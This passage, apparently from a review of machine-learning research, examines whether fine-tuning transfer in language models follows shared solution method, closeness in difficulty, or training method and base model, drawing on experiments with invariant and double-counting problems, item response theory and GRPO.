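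A single target would not be enough. If the quarrels cell happened to contain clearer solutions than the hats cell, it could be the better source for the gamblers without any help from the shared method. To show how rotation deals with this, Goudarzi and colleagues write accuracy as a sum:

*A*(*σ* → *τ*) = *μ* + *u*(*σ*) + *v*(*τ*) + *w*(*σ*, *τ*).

Here *μ* is an overall average, *u* is how good the source is for any target, and *v* is how easy the target is after any training. The last term, *w*, is the interaction, or the effect specific to this pair of source and target. Both halves of a contrast have the same target, so *μ* and *v* cancel and the source terms remain. In the table, P and C stand for the two topics, and I and D for invariant reasoning and double counting.

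| Target | Same-approach source | Same-topic source | Source quality in the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI (gamblers) | CI | PD | *u*(CI) − *u*(PD) |
| CI (quarrels) | PI | CD | *u*(PI) − *u*(CD) |
| PD (hats) | CD | PI | *u*(CD) − *u*(PI) |
| CD (committees) | PD | CI | *u*(PD) − *u*(CI) |

Each source appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the last column sums to zero. If training on CI raised every score by 8 points, the contrast would be 8 points too high for PI and 8 points too low for CD, and the average would not change.

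The interactions don't cancel, because *w* belongs to a pair of cells and each pair of source and target occurs only once. The remainder is the average *w* of the same-approach pairs minus the average *w* of the same-topic pairs. This difference should remain, since the benefit of a shared method is itself an interaction. But the effect of anything else the two invariant cells have in common remains too. If their solutions also shared a layout that added 6 points in each direction, the contrasts for PI and CI would both rise by 6 and the average by 3.

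The contrast also subtracts any gain from a shared topic. So an advantage of 10 points could mean that a shared method adds 10 points and a shared topic adds none, or that the method adds 14 and the topic adds 4.

### Forty comparisons, all in one direction

Same-approach training did better for all five models and all four targets, by an average of 10.8 points. Goudarzi and colleagues then built a second set of 800 problems in the same way, with number theory and geometry as the topics and two new methods. Pigeonhole reasoning, which solves the sock problem in the previous section, relies on the fact that if there are more objects than boxes, at least two objects must share a box. Complement reasoning counts everything and subtracts the unwanted cases. Each combination of topic and method had 200 problems, 180 of them for training. Same-approach training again did better in all 20 combinations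 of model and target, by an average of 14.3 points.

| Model | Untrained accuracy | Change, same approach | Change, same topic | Advantage | Advantage, second design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.6 | +9.9 | −6.3 | 16.2 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0 | +14.4 | +4.0 | 10.5 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 2.0 | +17.3 | +7.1 | 10.2 | 14.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.7 | +11.5 | +2.4 | 9.1 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.8 | +10.9 | +2.8 | 8.2 | 13.0 |

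All columns except the last refer to the first design, and discrepancies of 0.1 are due to rounding. The 95 percent confidence intervals for all ten advantages exclude zero. These intervals account only for chance variation in which problems were in the test, but training with another seed made little difference. Across individual models and seeds, the advantage ranged from 7.4 to 16.5 points in the first design and from 10.0 to 17.1 in the second.

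In the first design, training on the same method had its largest advantage over training on the same topic when Qwen was tested on combinatorics problems with invariants. Untrained, Qwen solved 28.8 percent of the 500 problems (144). It solved 50.8 percent (254) after training on probability problems with invariants and 22.9 percent (about 115) after training on combinatorics problems with double counting. Of the 27.9-point difference, 22.0 points are improvement over the untrained model and 5.9 are harm from the same-topic examples.

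The 40 comparisons are not fully independent, because all five models trained on the same problems and each trained copy is used in two comparisons, once as the same-approach source and once as the same-topic source. A quirk of one cell would therefore appear in the results for all five models. The second design guards against this better than the extra models do, but the same generator and filter produced both designs.

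The advantage also varies a lot by target. Averaged over the models, it was 19.5 points for combinatorics with invariants and 12.0 for probability with invariants, but only 6.2 and 5.6 for the two double-counting cells. Goudarzi and colleagues warn against concluding from this that invariant reasoning transfers more easily. If both invariant cells were better sources overall, they would raise the contrasts for invariant targets and lower the others by the same amount. A uniform method effect of 10.8 points and a source advantage of about 5 points would give roughly 16 for invariant targets and 6 for double-counting targets, close to the observed averages.

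The contrasts for the gamblers and the committees use the same two sources with their roles exchanged, so averaging just these two cancels out source quality. Their average is 9.1 points, compared with 12.6 for the other two targets. If the method effect were uniform, the two averages would be equal, so some interaction varies from cell to cell, but the advantage is substantial in both halves of the design.

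### More parameters and fewer examples

LoRA limits how much a model can change, and a shared method might matter less when training can alter every parameter. Goudarzi and colleagues repeated the first design with full fine-tuning and one seed. The advantage averaged 11.1 points across four models, compared with 12.0 for the matching LoRA runs, and was positive in all 16 comparisons. They left out Mistral, whose training did not converge and whose advantage was 0.5 points. Full fine-tuning increased the advantage for Qwen (from 16.5 to 19.8) and DeepSeek (from 10.4 to 12.2) but reduced it for Llama (from 11.4 to 6.9) and Gemma (from 9.6 to 5.4). Gemma's advantage was 0.4 points, or two problems out of 500, on each of the two double-counting targets.

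They also varied the number of training examples, again with one seed:

| Averages over five models | 150 examples | 300 examples | 450 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change, same approach | +9.7 | +11.0 | +13.3 |
| Change, same topic | +2.2 | +1.3 | +1.9 |
| Advantage | 7.5 | 9.7 | 11.4 |

Adding more same-approach examples continued to help, while adding more same-topic examples did not. Training steps also rose with the number of examples, from about 30 to 87, so longer training may account for some of the improvement. Qwen is an exception. Its gain from same-approach training was 11.1 points with 150 examples and 10.2 with 450, and the advantage over same-topic training grew only because same-topic training hurt performance more.

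The first 150 examples produced almost three quarters of the same-approach gain. A model learning double counting from scratch would probably need more than 30 small updates, so it seems more likely that training made the models use a method they had seen in pretraining. This is compatible with the shared-method view, which is about which examples help rather than how they help.

### Similar statements, similar solutions

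Goudarzi and colleagues tested whether same-approach problems help more only because their wording is closer to the target's. For each target problem, they found the most similar problem statement in each source. The average embedding similarity, where 1 means identical, was 0.739 for same-topic sources and 0.705 for same-approach sources. The average TF–IDF similarity, which measures shared words, was 0.260 and 0.232. The same-topic problems were slightly closer to the target, yet they helped less. The second design is more convincing on this point because the gap is much wider: 0.727 against 0.544 for embeddings, and 0.306 against 0.116 for shared words.

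The one exception is combinatorics with invariants, the cell with the largest advantage. There, the nearest statement came from the same-approach source for 52.8 percent of problems and from the same-topic source for 47.0 percent, so surface similarity may have contributed to the advantage. It can't explain the advantage for probability with invariants, where the nearest statement came from the same-topic source for 63.0 percent of problems.

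All these figures compare problem statements. Goudarzi and colleagues defend this choice because a model under test is given only the statement. But the model was trained on solutions and has to produce one. Two solutions that use an invariant, written by the same generator, may share stock sentences, an order of presentation and a typical form of answer, and any of these could raise the score on a same-approach target. Rotation would not remove this effect, because it depends on whether the training solutions and the target share an approach.

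Measuring how similar the solutions are would not settle the matter either. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared standard measures of wording and embedding distance with people's judgments of whether two correct solutions to the same MATH problem used the same approach. Correct solutions to the same problem had a median word overlap of 61.2 percent, largely because most of them restate the conditions and set up the problem alike. Light rewording, such as turning *y* = *mx* + *b* into *mx* − *y* + *b* = 0, was enough to make two solutions with the same approach measure as less similar than two with different approaches. Goudarzi and colleagues cite this work as their reason for treating similarity scores as descriptive. A stronger test would be to rewrite the same-approach solutions in a different style and notation, train on them again and see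 how much of the advantage remains.

The form of the answers may also explain some of the transfer, particularly in the second design, where the average advantage was 24.7 points for pigeonhole targets and 3.7 for complement targets. In many pigeonhole problems, the task is to find the smallest number that guarantees something, which is one more than the largest number that avoids it. A model could learn from number theory to work out the worst case and add one, and this habit would help in geometry. Llama's score on geometry problems with pigeonhole reasoning rose from 0.5 to 38.8 percent after training on number theory, but only to 3.3 percent after training on other geometry problems. Whether the habit counts as the method or as a shortcut depends partly on definitions, but it is narrower than recognizing that a problem about points in a square can be treated as one about objects in boxes.

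*Learning Beyond Pattern Matching?* (Guo, Didolkar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper, found no benefit from a shared skill. The experiment combined four arithmetic operations with four formats, such as a plain question or a short story. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters on problems that shared either the operation or the format with the test, and estimated how much the probability of a correct answer changed. For Code Llama, the average change was 0.25 with a shared operation and 0.21 with a shared format. For Llemma, a model trained on mathematical text, it was 0.29 and 0.33. Both kinds of training made Mistral worse, especially training on the shared operation. Guo and colleagues also found that training on one skill changed scores on other skills by similar amounts, and concluded that the models had adapted to the format.

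The two results can both be right. The arithmetic examples in Guo and colleagues' synthetic set consist of a question and a number, with no solution steps to learn from, and Llemma and Mistral could already add and subtract almost perfectly. Goudarzi and colleagues trained on full solutions to problems that most of their models nearly always got wrong. If these differences explain the results, the shared-method view holds for worked solutions but not for question-and-answer data in general.

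### Starting from almost nothing

Before training, four of the five models scored between 0.0 and 4.0 percent on every cell of the first design and between 0.0 and 1.5 percent in the second. These scores understate their mathematical ability. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced DeepSeek-Math-7B, reports that the model scored 36.2 percent on the competition problems in MATH when the prompt contained worked examples. An early version of Mistral 7B scored 14.3 percent on the same test.

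Base models often fail without examples because they don't produce an answer. According to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), the template around a question is crucial for getting a base model to answer it instead of continuing the text. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the Llama model used here. Without examples, it scored 0.5 percent on MATH-500, and the software could extract no answer from 94 percent of its responses. With four worked examples in the prompt, it scored 18.7 percent. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), three worked examples raised the accuracy of the base version of Gemma 2 9B by 20 to 54 points.

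Llama's average rises from 1 to 15 percent after same-approach training, but a good part of that gain may come from learning to finish a solution and state the result. The warning by Goudarzi and colleagues about low starting scores already allows for this, and the comparison with same-topic training is a stronger reply. The same-topic solutions came from the same generator and would teach a model to finish and state an answer just as well. If the models lacked only that skill, both kinds of training should have helped about equally, but same-topic training left Gemma below 5 percent on every target. The objection could still hold only if the useful conventions differ between invariant and double-counting problems.

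Two additions would help to measure what remains. The first is a baseline with a few worked examples in the prompt, which would show how many of these problems each model could already solve. The second is a score that the contrast leaves out. The experiment also trained a copy of each model on the fourth cell, the committees, which shares neither topic nor method with the gamblers. That copy's score on the gamblers would show how much any training on solutions of this kind helps, and hence how much a shared topic and a shared method each add.

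Even after same-approach training, the four weaker models still did poorly on the harder targets. They scored between 3.7 and 9.7 percent on combinatorics problems with double counting, so an advantage of a few points there comes from a small fraction of the problems.

### Problems with one natural solution

The filter kept problems that gpt-oss-120b solved by the intended method without being told to use it. Goudarzi and colleagues chose this filter so that the labels would describe how a solver naturally approaches the problems rather than a method imposed by instruction. This addresses the difficulty that a problem's structure depends on how it is solved.

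It also favors problems that one method solves best and in which that method is easy to spot. The remaining problems may therefore contain strong cues. For instance, a question about the final state after a repeated move strongly suggests an invariant. Training on such problems in one topic could teach a model to respond to the same cues in another. That would still be transfer of a method, but it might be much weaker on competition problems, which are often written to hide the method. Both designs use only generated problems, so they can't show how much weaker the transfer would be.

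The labels are probably sound. Lee and colleagues tested a language model as a judge of whether two solutions share an approach, and it matched the human labels for 85 percent of 80 pairs. The human annotators agreed with each other on 64 of the pairs (80 percent), and the model differed from them on only two of those. Naming the method behind a solution is a somewhat different task, and Goudarzi and colleagues list solutions that blur their two categories, such as the fair-game argument that solves the gamblers problem and sums of yes-or-no events, which could solve the hats problem. Requiring three judges to agree should have removed many such cases, but it also made the set even tidier.

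Goudarzi and colleagues concede the larger gap that final answers don't reveal the mechanism. They could have checked it directly by labeling the methods in the trained models' own solutions, since they already had the judges to do it.

### Where same-approach training did not help

Same-approach training beat the untrained model in 38 of the 40 comparisons. Both exceptions involve Qwen, the only model with a respectable starting score. On probability problems with double counting, Qwen's score fell from 45.2 percent to 44.9 after same-approach training and to 38.5 after same-topic training. On geometry problems with pigeonhole reasoning, it fell from 65.5 to 61.8 and 36.7, respectively. The 25.2-point gap in the second case counts as evidence for the shared-method view, but it only shows that same-approach training did less harm, since Qwen did best on those problems with no training.

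These are the cells on which the untrained Qwen did best in each design. One explanation is that it already used the right method there, so it learned little from the examples and the side effects of training dominated. Such side effects are common when a capable model trains on another model's writing. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), the larger Qwen3-8B lost about 5 points on graduate-level science questions after training on a teacher model's correct solutions, but gained almost 3 when the training solutions were made to resemble its own. If so, each of Qwen's scores combines a loss from unfamiliar writing with a gain from the method, and only the gain depends on the source.

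Goudarzi and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They point out that a positive contrast doesn't mean that either source improved the model, so they report changes from the untrained score. For the other four models, same-approach training improved every target in both designs, so its advantage is not just that it did less harm. But those models started near zero. The only evidence that a shared method improves a model that can already solve many of the problems comes from Qwen, whose average gain was 9.9 points in the first design and 4.0 in the second.

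Qwen's untrained scores also give a rough measure of each cell's difficulty, which the comparison of GSM8K, SVAMP and MATH could not separate from solution method.

| Target, with untrained score | Same-approach source | Same-topic source | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, invariants (28.4) | 28.8 | 45.2 | 15.5 |
| Combinatorics, invariants (28.8) | 28.4 | 28.0 | 27.9 |
| Probability, double counting (45.2) | 28.0 | 28.4 | 6.3 |
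| Combinatorics, double counting (28.0) | 45.2 | 28.8 | 15.1 |

For Qwen, closeness in average difficulty doesn't account for the benefit of a shared method. If it did, same-approach training should have its largest advantage where its source is closer to the target in difficulty than the same-topic source is. The same-approach source is clearly closer only in the first row. In the last row the same-topic source is much closer, yet the advantage is almost the same as in the first. In the second row the two sources are equally hard, and the advantage is largest. This check is coarse because a cell's average hides the spread between its easiest and hardest problems, and it can't be repeated with the other four models because they scored too close to zero.

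## The view that transfer follows closeness in difficulty

On this view, a model gains most on problems about as hard as those it trained on, and the method behind them matters less. One reason to expect this is that knowing a method can be the smaller part of solving a problem. Double counting solves the problem below as well as the committees problem:

> Three judges each pass or fail 20 singers. Must some two of the judges agree about at least 7 of them?

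The problem can be solved by counting the times two judges agree about a singer. There are only two verdicts, so at least two of the three judges agree about each singer, which gives at least 20 agreements. The judges form three pairs, and if no pair agreed about more than 6 singers, there would be at most 18 agreements. Some pair must therefore agree about at least 7, so the answer is yes. Most of the difficulty here is in finding what to count, which is almost stated in the committees problem. Hundreds of solutions like the committees one might therefore help a model less than solutions to hard problems of other kinds, in which the solver tries several ideas, drops the bad ones and checks the rest.

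Solution length could matter too. A model trained on two-line solutions may learn to stop early, and one trained on long solutions may overcomplicate easy questions.

### Five studies that disagree

People struggle to write correct solutions to very hard problems, so researchers asked whether models could learn from easy examples instead. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found that easy examples were nearly enough. Their main model was the base version of Llama 2 70B, which is larger than most models in this literature. They used up to ten examples in the prompt, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states, or fine-tuning on 160 examples with QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA. Six of their seven measures of difficulty were human ones, such as school grade, expert rating or number of solution steps,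 and the seventh was based on how well smaller models predicted the answers.

They tested on hard questions only and reported the supervision gap recovered:

(*E* − *U*) / (*H* − *U*)

Here *E*, *H* and *U* are the accuracies after training on easy data, after training on hard data and without training. If the untrained model scores 30 percent, the easy-trained one 44 and the hard-trained one 50, easy data recovers 14 of the 20 points gained from hard data, or 70 percent. The measured figure was usually between 70 and 100 percent on four question-answering benchmarks. It was lower for fine-tuning on GSM8K and when the gap in difficulty was very wide. On college science and mathematics questions, prompts with eighth-grade examples recovered 74 percent and prompts with third-grade examples recovered 57 percent.

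In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the human difficulty levels in MATH, counting levels 1 to 3 as easy and 4 and 5 as hard. After supervised fine-tuning on easy problems alone, the 7-billion-parameter Llemma scored 30.0 percent on MATH-500, against 31.4 after training on all levels. For the 34-billion-parameter version, the scores were 32.2 and 35.4. They then trained a separate model on easy problems to judge solution steps and used its judgments as the reward in reinforcement learning. With this method, the smaller Llemma reached 34.0 percent, one point above an earlier model trained on all levels. Most of the improvement over fine-tuning on easy problems alone was on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1 to 53.8 percent. On hard problems it rose from 14.9 to 16.0 percent, a gain of about three problems.

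In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that hard training data did better at improving consistency, the chance that a model solves an easy problem given that it has solved a harder version. The easy problem's steps are always a subset of the harder one's. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 2,500 GSM8K problems and varied the share that needed many steps. Consistency generally rose with that share and was highest when the share was 80 percent. Harder examples in the prompt also raised consistency. However, consistency differs from accuracy, because a model that solves very few hard problems can still be consistent if it also solves their easier versions.

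Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, came closest to the view that transfer follows closeness in difficulty. They rated the difficulty of competition problems and chess puzzles by how people performed on them, and of GSM8K problems by how thousands of language models performed. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on competition problems and on GSM8K, and a chess-playing version of GPT-2 on the puzzles, using one of seven difficulty bands at a time. They compared each result with that of training on a random mixture of the same size. The gains were largest where training and test difficulty matched, but for GSM8K this pattern faded as the training problems got harder.

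Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, used reinforcement learning with GRPO instead. They rated the difficulty of each GSM8K problem by how often the model itself solved it in five attempts, then trained the model on a tenth of the problems. The table gives the gains on the GSM8K test set in percentage points.

| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
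|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

Training on the hardest problems worked best for every model, but only narrowly for Llama and Phi-4. The size of the gains is also suspicious. Qwen3-4B gained 34.2 points, so it must have started at or below 65.8 percent, yet Zouak and colleagues measured 83 percent before any training. Some of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format. Pikus and colleagues also report that only training on the hardest tenth improved Qwen3-4B on the 2025 AIME. On that 15-question test, the model solved six questions at least once in eight attempts, up from five before training.

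### Measuring difficulty with item response theory

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, suspected that human judgments of difficulty had caused some of this disagreement. They replaced those judgments with item response theory, a method testing organizations use to estimate how hard exam questions are and how able the students are. They treated language models as the students.

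The simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives each model an ability *θ* and each problem a difficulty *β* on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer is

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(*β* − *θ*)),

where exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Take a model with an ability of 1. On an easy problem with a difficulty of −1, the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 88 percent. On a hard problem with a difficulty of 3, it is 1 / (1 + exp(2)), or 12 percent. When ability and difficulty are equal, it is 50 percent. For a weaker model with an ability of 0, the same two problems give 73 and 5 percent.

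Software estimates the abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best explain a table of right and wrong answers. The formula gives each problem a single difficulty value, so it assumes that all models find the same problems hard. If every model has answered every problem, the formula ranks the problems exactly as their failure rates do. The number of models therefore matters more than the formula for sorting problems into groups.

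More elaborate versions relax the assumption. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, a 2026 paper on language models, fits a version that adds a guessing rate and a number for how sharply each problem separates strong models from weak ones. With a guessing rate of 25 percent, as on a question with four options, the 12 percent above would become 34 percent. Kordi and colleagues tried several such versions but kept the simple one because the others could misplace problems. A four-parameter version put problems that no model had solved near the middle of the scale.

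### Training on one difficulty bin at a time

Kordi and colleagues collected existing answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that recorded open models' test results. Between 4,354 and 5,870 models had answered each of six benchmarks. The six were GSM8K, MATH, ARC (school science), MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects), BIG-Bench Hard (a mixture of reasoning tasks) and MuSR (long stories with a puzzle to solve). Repeating the estimates with a random quarter of the models left the order of the problems almost unchanged.

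They divided each benchmark into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. They fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. Gains were largest in bins next to the training bin and shrank with distance, sometimes until the fine-tuned model did worse than the original. After training on the easiest MMLU-Pro bin, for example, Qwen2.5 14B did well on nearby bins but much worse from the middle of the scale upward. After training on the hardest BIG-Bench Hard bins, it lost accuracy on easy problems.

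On GSM8K, the pattern depended on the model family. Training on one difficulty bin gave Qwen2.5 models moderate gains on other bins, but Llama models gained nothing on most of them. The bins were the same for both families, so distance in difficulty can't explain the contrast. Some property of the models, or how well the GSM8K solutions suited them, must also have mattered.

The MATH results fit the general finding that neither easy nor hard training data helped consistently across the range, but they are a limited test. Kordi and colleagues used only level 5 problems, so even their easiest MATH bin contains problems that Hendrycks and colleagues considered hard. Training on the original solutions also made every model much worse, so Kordi and colleagues replaced them with correct solutions sampled from Qwen2.5 14B for the Qwen models and from Llama 3.1 8B for the Llama models. Changing the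 source of the solutions could reverse a large loss, which suggests that some losses far from the training bin are side effects of unfamiliar writing.

Small differences between these scores may not be meaningful. A GSM8K or MATH bin has about 130 problems, so a score on one bin can easily be off by 7 or 8 points in either direction, and each model was trained with a single random seed. The test also cut answers off after 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, which is short for a competition problem. A model that had learned to write long solutions from a hard bin could lose points by running out of space.

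### What people and models find hard

Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty poorly predict which questions are hard for models. They compared the two using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The number of solution steps had a correlation of 0.49 with model-based difficulty in GSM8K and −0.08 in MATH. One third-grade ARC question is about what happens to a rolling ball when it is pushed in the direction it is already moving. The correct answer is that it speeds up, but both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. This question was in the hardest bin, while an eighth-grade question about the drawbacks of dams was in the easiest.

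The MATH figure probably understates the correlation, since level 5 problems vary less in difficulty than the whole collection. Still, weak correlations could make transfer from easy to hard data look better than it is. If many of the problems people label "hard" are easy for models, training on the "easy" set also prepares a model for much of the "hard" set.

This can't fully account for the results of Hase and colleagues, who found similar recovery with their model-based measure. Their recovery figure compares easy data with hard data, so 100 percent means the two were equally useful, even if neither helped much. On ARC, the difficulty of the training data made little difference in either study. Hase and colleagues found no difference between easy and hard examples in the prompt, and Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain from any training bin. Hase and colleagues also started from a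 base model, which can gain a lot just from being shown how to answer. They suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, whatever the difficulty of the question. The instruction-tuned models that Kordi and colleagues used had less to gain in this way.

### Could shared methods produce the same pattern?

Kordi and colleagues sorted problems by difficulty but did not match the bins by method, so neighboring bins may also need a more similar mix of methods. A small calculation shows how this could produce the whole pattern. Suppose each problem in a benchmark needs either method A or method B, and the share that needs A is 90 percent in the easiest bins, 50 percent in the middle and 10 percent in the hardest. Suppose also that difficulty has no effect on transfer, and that the gain is 10 points multiplied by the chance that a random training problem and a random test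 problem need the same method.

| Test bin, after training on an easy bin | Chance of a shared method | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Another easy bin | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 | 8.2 points |
| Middle bin | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 5.0 points |
| Hard bin | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 1.8 points |

Gains fall steadily with distance in difficulty even though difficulty does nothing.

Closeness in difficulty is most likely to reflect similarity of task in BIG-Bench Hard, which combines 23 tasks that have little in common. One problem in its easiest bin is to evaluate a short logical expression. If several bins consist mostly of such expressions and others mostly of longer puzzles, then training on a nearby bin largely means training on the same task. GSM8K is more uniform, since all its problems combine the same four operations. The Qwen models did transfer across difficulty levels on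 GSM8K, as the shared-method view predicts, though the Llama results fit that view less well.

Difficulty and ways of reasoning also seem to change together from one benchmark to another. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) sorts parts of models' written reasoning into types such as recalling, applying and evaluating. In the middle of a solution, the share spent on applying a procedure reaches about 47 percent on GSM8K and 40 percent on GSM-Hard, and it falls fastest on MATH-500. GSM-Hard only makes the numbers in GSM8K's problems larger, so its lower share reflects added difficulty while the method stays the same. The steeper fall on MATH-500 could reflect added difficulty or a change in method.

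The design that Goudarzi and colleagues used for topic and method could separate the two explanations. Each cell would combine a method with a difficulty level, such as easy double counting or hard invariants. If the target were hard double counting, one copy of the model would train on easy double counting and another on hard invariants. Using each cell in turn as the target would cancel differences in source quality. The copy trained on hard invariants should do better if transfer follows closeness in difficulty, and worse if it follows shared method.

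### Difficulty relative to the model in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the difficulty of the training problems affects how much a model learns, largely regardless of the target task. GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem and learns from the difference between each attempt's reward and the average. If six of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.75, so the difference is +0.25 for each correct attempt and −0.75 for each wrong one. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

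Pikus and colleagues explain their result by how often a model's attempts at the same problem include both successes and failures. With eight attempts, a model that solves a problem half the time will get such a mix 99 percent of the time. The figure is 34 percent at a success rate of 95 percent, and 8 percent at a success rate of 1 percent. When Qwen3-4B was trained on GSM8K, 34.1 percent of the training steps on the hardest tenth of problems had mixed outcomes, compared with 3.7 percent on the easiest tenth. For Llama 3.1 8B, which started out weaker, even the easiest tenth gave mixed outcomes in 20.9 percent of steps, and the choice of problems mattered much less.

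So their hardest GSM8K problems were within the model's ability, and training on harder ones can be useless. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports GRPO runs on separate difficulty groups of MATH problems, with three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Training on a middle group gave the best average scores, but they were less than one point above those from the full training set. Training on the hardest group, which included problems the model never solved, lowered the averages by 5.75, 11.24 and 1.07 points. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) reports a similar limit when difficulty changes during training. Moving from medium to somewhat harder problems helped in all three runs, but moving to even harder ones hurt.

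The effect of training difficulty also depends on the outcome measure. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B learned much more slowly from hard problems alone than from the full set. But on problems the base model could not solve, training on hard problems alone led to a higher final Pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts.

Labels based on a few attempts are also noisy. A model that solves a problem 20 percent of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row, so Pikus and colleagues could not reliably tell such a problem from an impossible one. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) finds that many problems labeled unlearnable improve during training, at roughly a third of the rate of learnable ones.

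These results show that the source should suit the model's current ability, not that it should be as hard as the target. Two other experiments support closeness in difficulty more directly. *POPE* (2026) found that adding easy problems to a hard training set sped up early progress on the hard problems, but left the model able to solve fewer of them in the end than training on hard problems alone. *DRIVE* (2025) reports that learning one hard programming problem can improve performance on other hard ones. But similarity in method could also explain both results, because the easy problems in *POPE* were not chosen to share methods with the hard ones, and the hard programming problems in *DRIVE* may need some of the same algorithms.

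### The same task at different difficulties

Other experiments keep the task the same and change its difficulty. *SkillFactory* (2025) uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It trains models on puzzles with three numbers and tests them on puzzles with four to six. In the most successful version, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the harder puzzles from 2.8 to 25.1 percent. These puzzles require the same method but a much larger search, so a wide gap in difficulty does not prevent transfer. However, about three quarters of them still went unsolved, and adding numbers is only one way to make a problem harder.

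*SkillCraft* (2026) reports something similar for AI agents that save working procedures and reuse them without further training. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success rate on hard tasks rose from 95 to 100 percent when it used procedures saved from easy tasks in the same family. The 95 percent baseline left little room for improvement, and running a stored procedure is a much easier form of transfer than learning one from examples.

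*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) comes closer to changing difficulty alone. It takes problems that a model can't solve, rewrites them in easier forms such as multiple choice, and moves to harder forms as the model improves. Up to 18.9 percent of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1 to 4 percent for earlier methods. The underlying mathematics is the same, so lowering the difficulty helped the model start learning. But a multiple-choice question can also be solved by eliminating options, so the rewriting may change the method too.

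To select training problems, *CircuitLens* (2026) scores them by the internal circuits a model uses for reasoning instead of by difficulty. Across 16,478 problems, the correlation between this score and the model's success rate was only 0.125. Training on low-scoring problems gave an advantage on benchmarks of medium difficulty, although almost none of the low-scoring problems were among the easiest. Their difficulty therefore can't explain why they helped. However, the score measures how a model processes a problem and doesn't identify a solution method such as double counting.

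## The view that training method and base model decide transfer

Two models that train on the same problems can improve on different tests, which similarity between tasks can't explain. The third view attributes such differences to the training method and to what each base model could already do. Both could matter. Supervised fine-tuning on the committees problem reinforces the method in the given solution, which might be double counting. Reinforcement learning rewards any attempt that ends with 9 committees, including one that tries different numbers until the seats add up, but only if the base model makes such an attempt.

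Most of the experiments on this question train models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and test them on other subjects.

### An audit of existing models

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested over 20 open models tuned for reasoning on twelve benchmarks in three groups. The mathematics group contains MATH-500, the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and OlympiadBench. The "other reasoning" group covers programming (LiveCodeBench), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), planning (ACPBench) and healthcare exams (HeadQA). The "non-reasoning" group covers questions about a passage (CoQA), exact instructions (IFEval), made-up facts (HaluEval) and common sense about time (MC-TACO).

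To compare the models, they defined a Transferability Index. The relative gain on a benchmark is the change in score divided by the base model's score, so a rise from 40 to 50 percent is a relative gain of 25 percent. If Δ*R* is the average relative gain over a group, then

TI(other) = 100 × Δ*R*(other) / Δ*R*(math).

The index for non-reasoning tasks has the same form. For a model that improved at mathematics, an index of 20 means that its scores on those tasks rose a fifth as much in relative terms, and a negative index means that they fell.

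The index for non-reasoning tasks was negative for all nine SFT models with a reported index and positive for five of the six RL models. The contrast is weaker for other reasoning tasks, where eight of the nine SFT models had a positive index and two of the six RL models (10.0 and 15.8) fell below the median SFT model (16.8).

The models also had different starting points. Seven of the nine SFT models began as instruction-tuned models, which developers had already trained to follow requests, while all six RL models began as plain base models. An instruction-tuned model has more instruction-following ability to lose. On IFEval, the SFT model OpenThinker2-7B fell from 80.0 percent to 47.7, while the RL model SimpleRL-7B rose from 47.4 to 48.4. The index shows a large loss for the first model and a small gain for the second, although they finished with nearly the same score.

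### The same problems, two training methods

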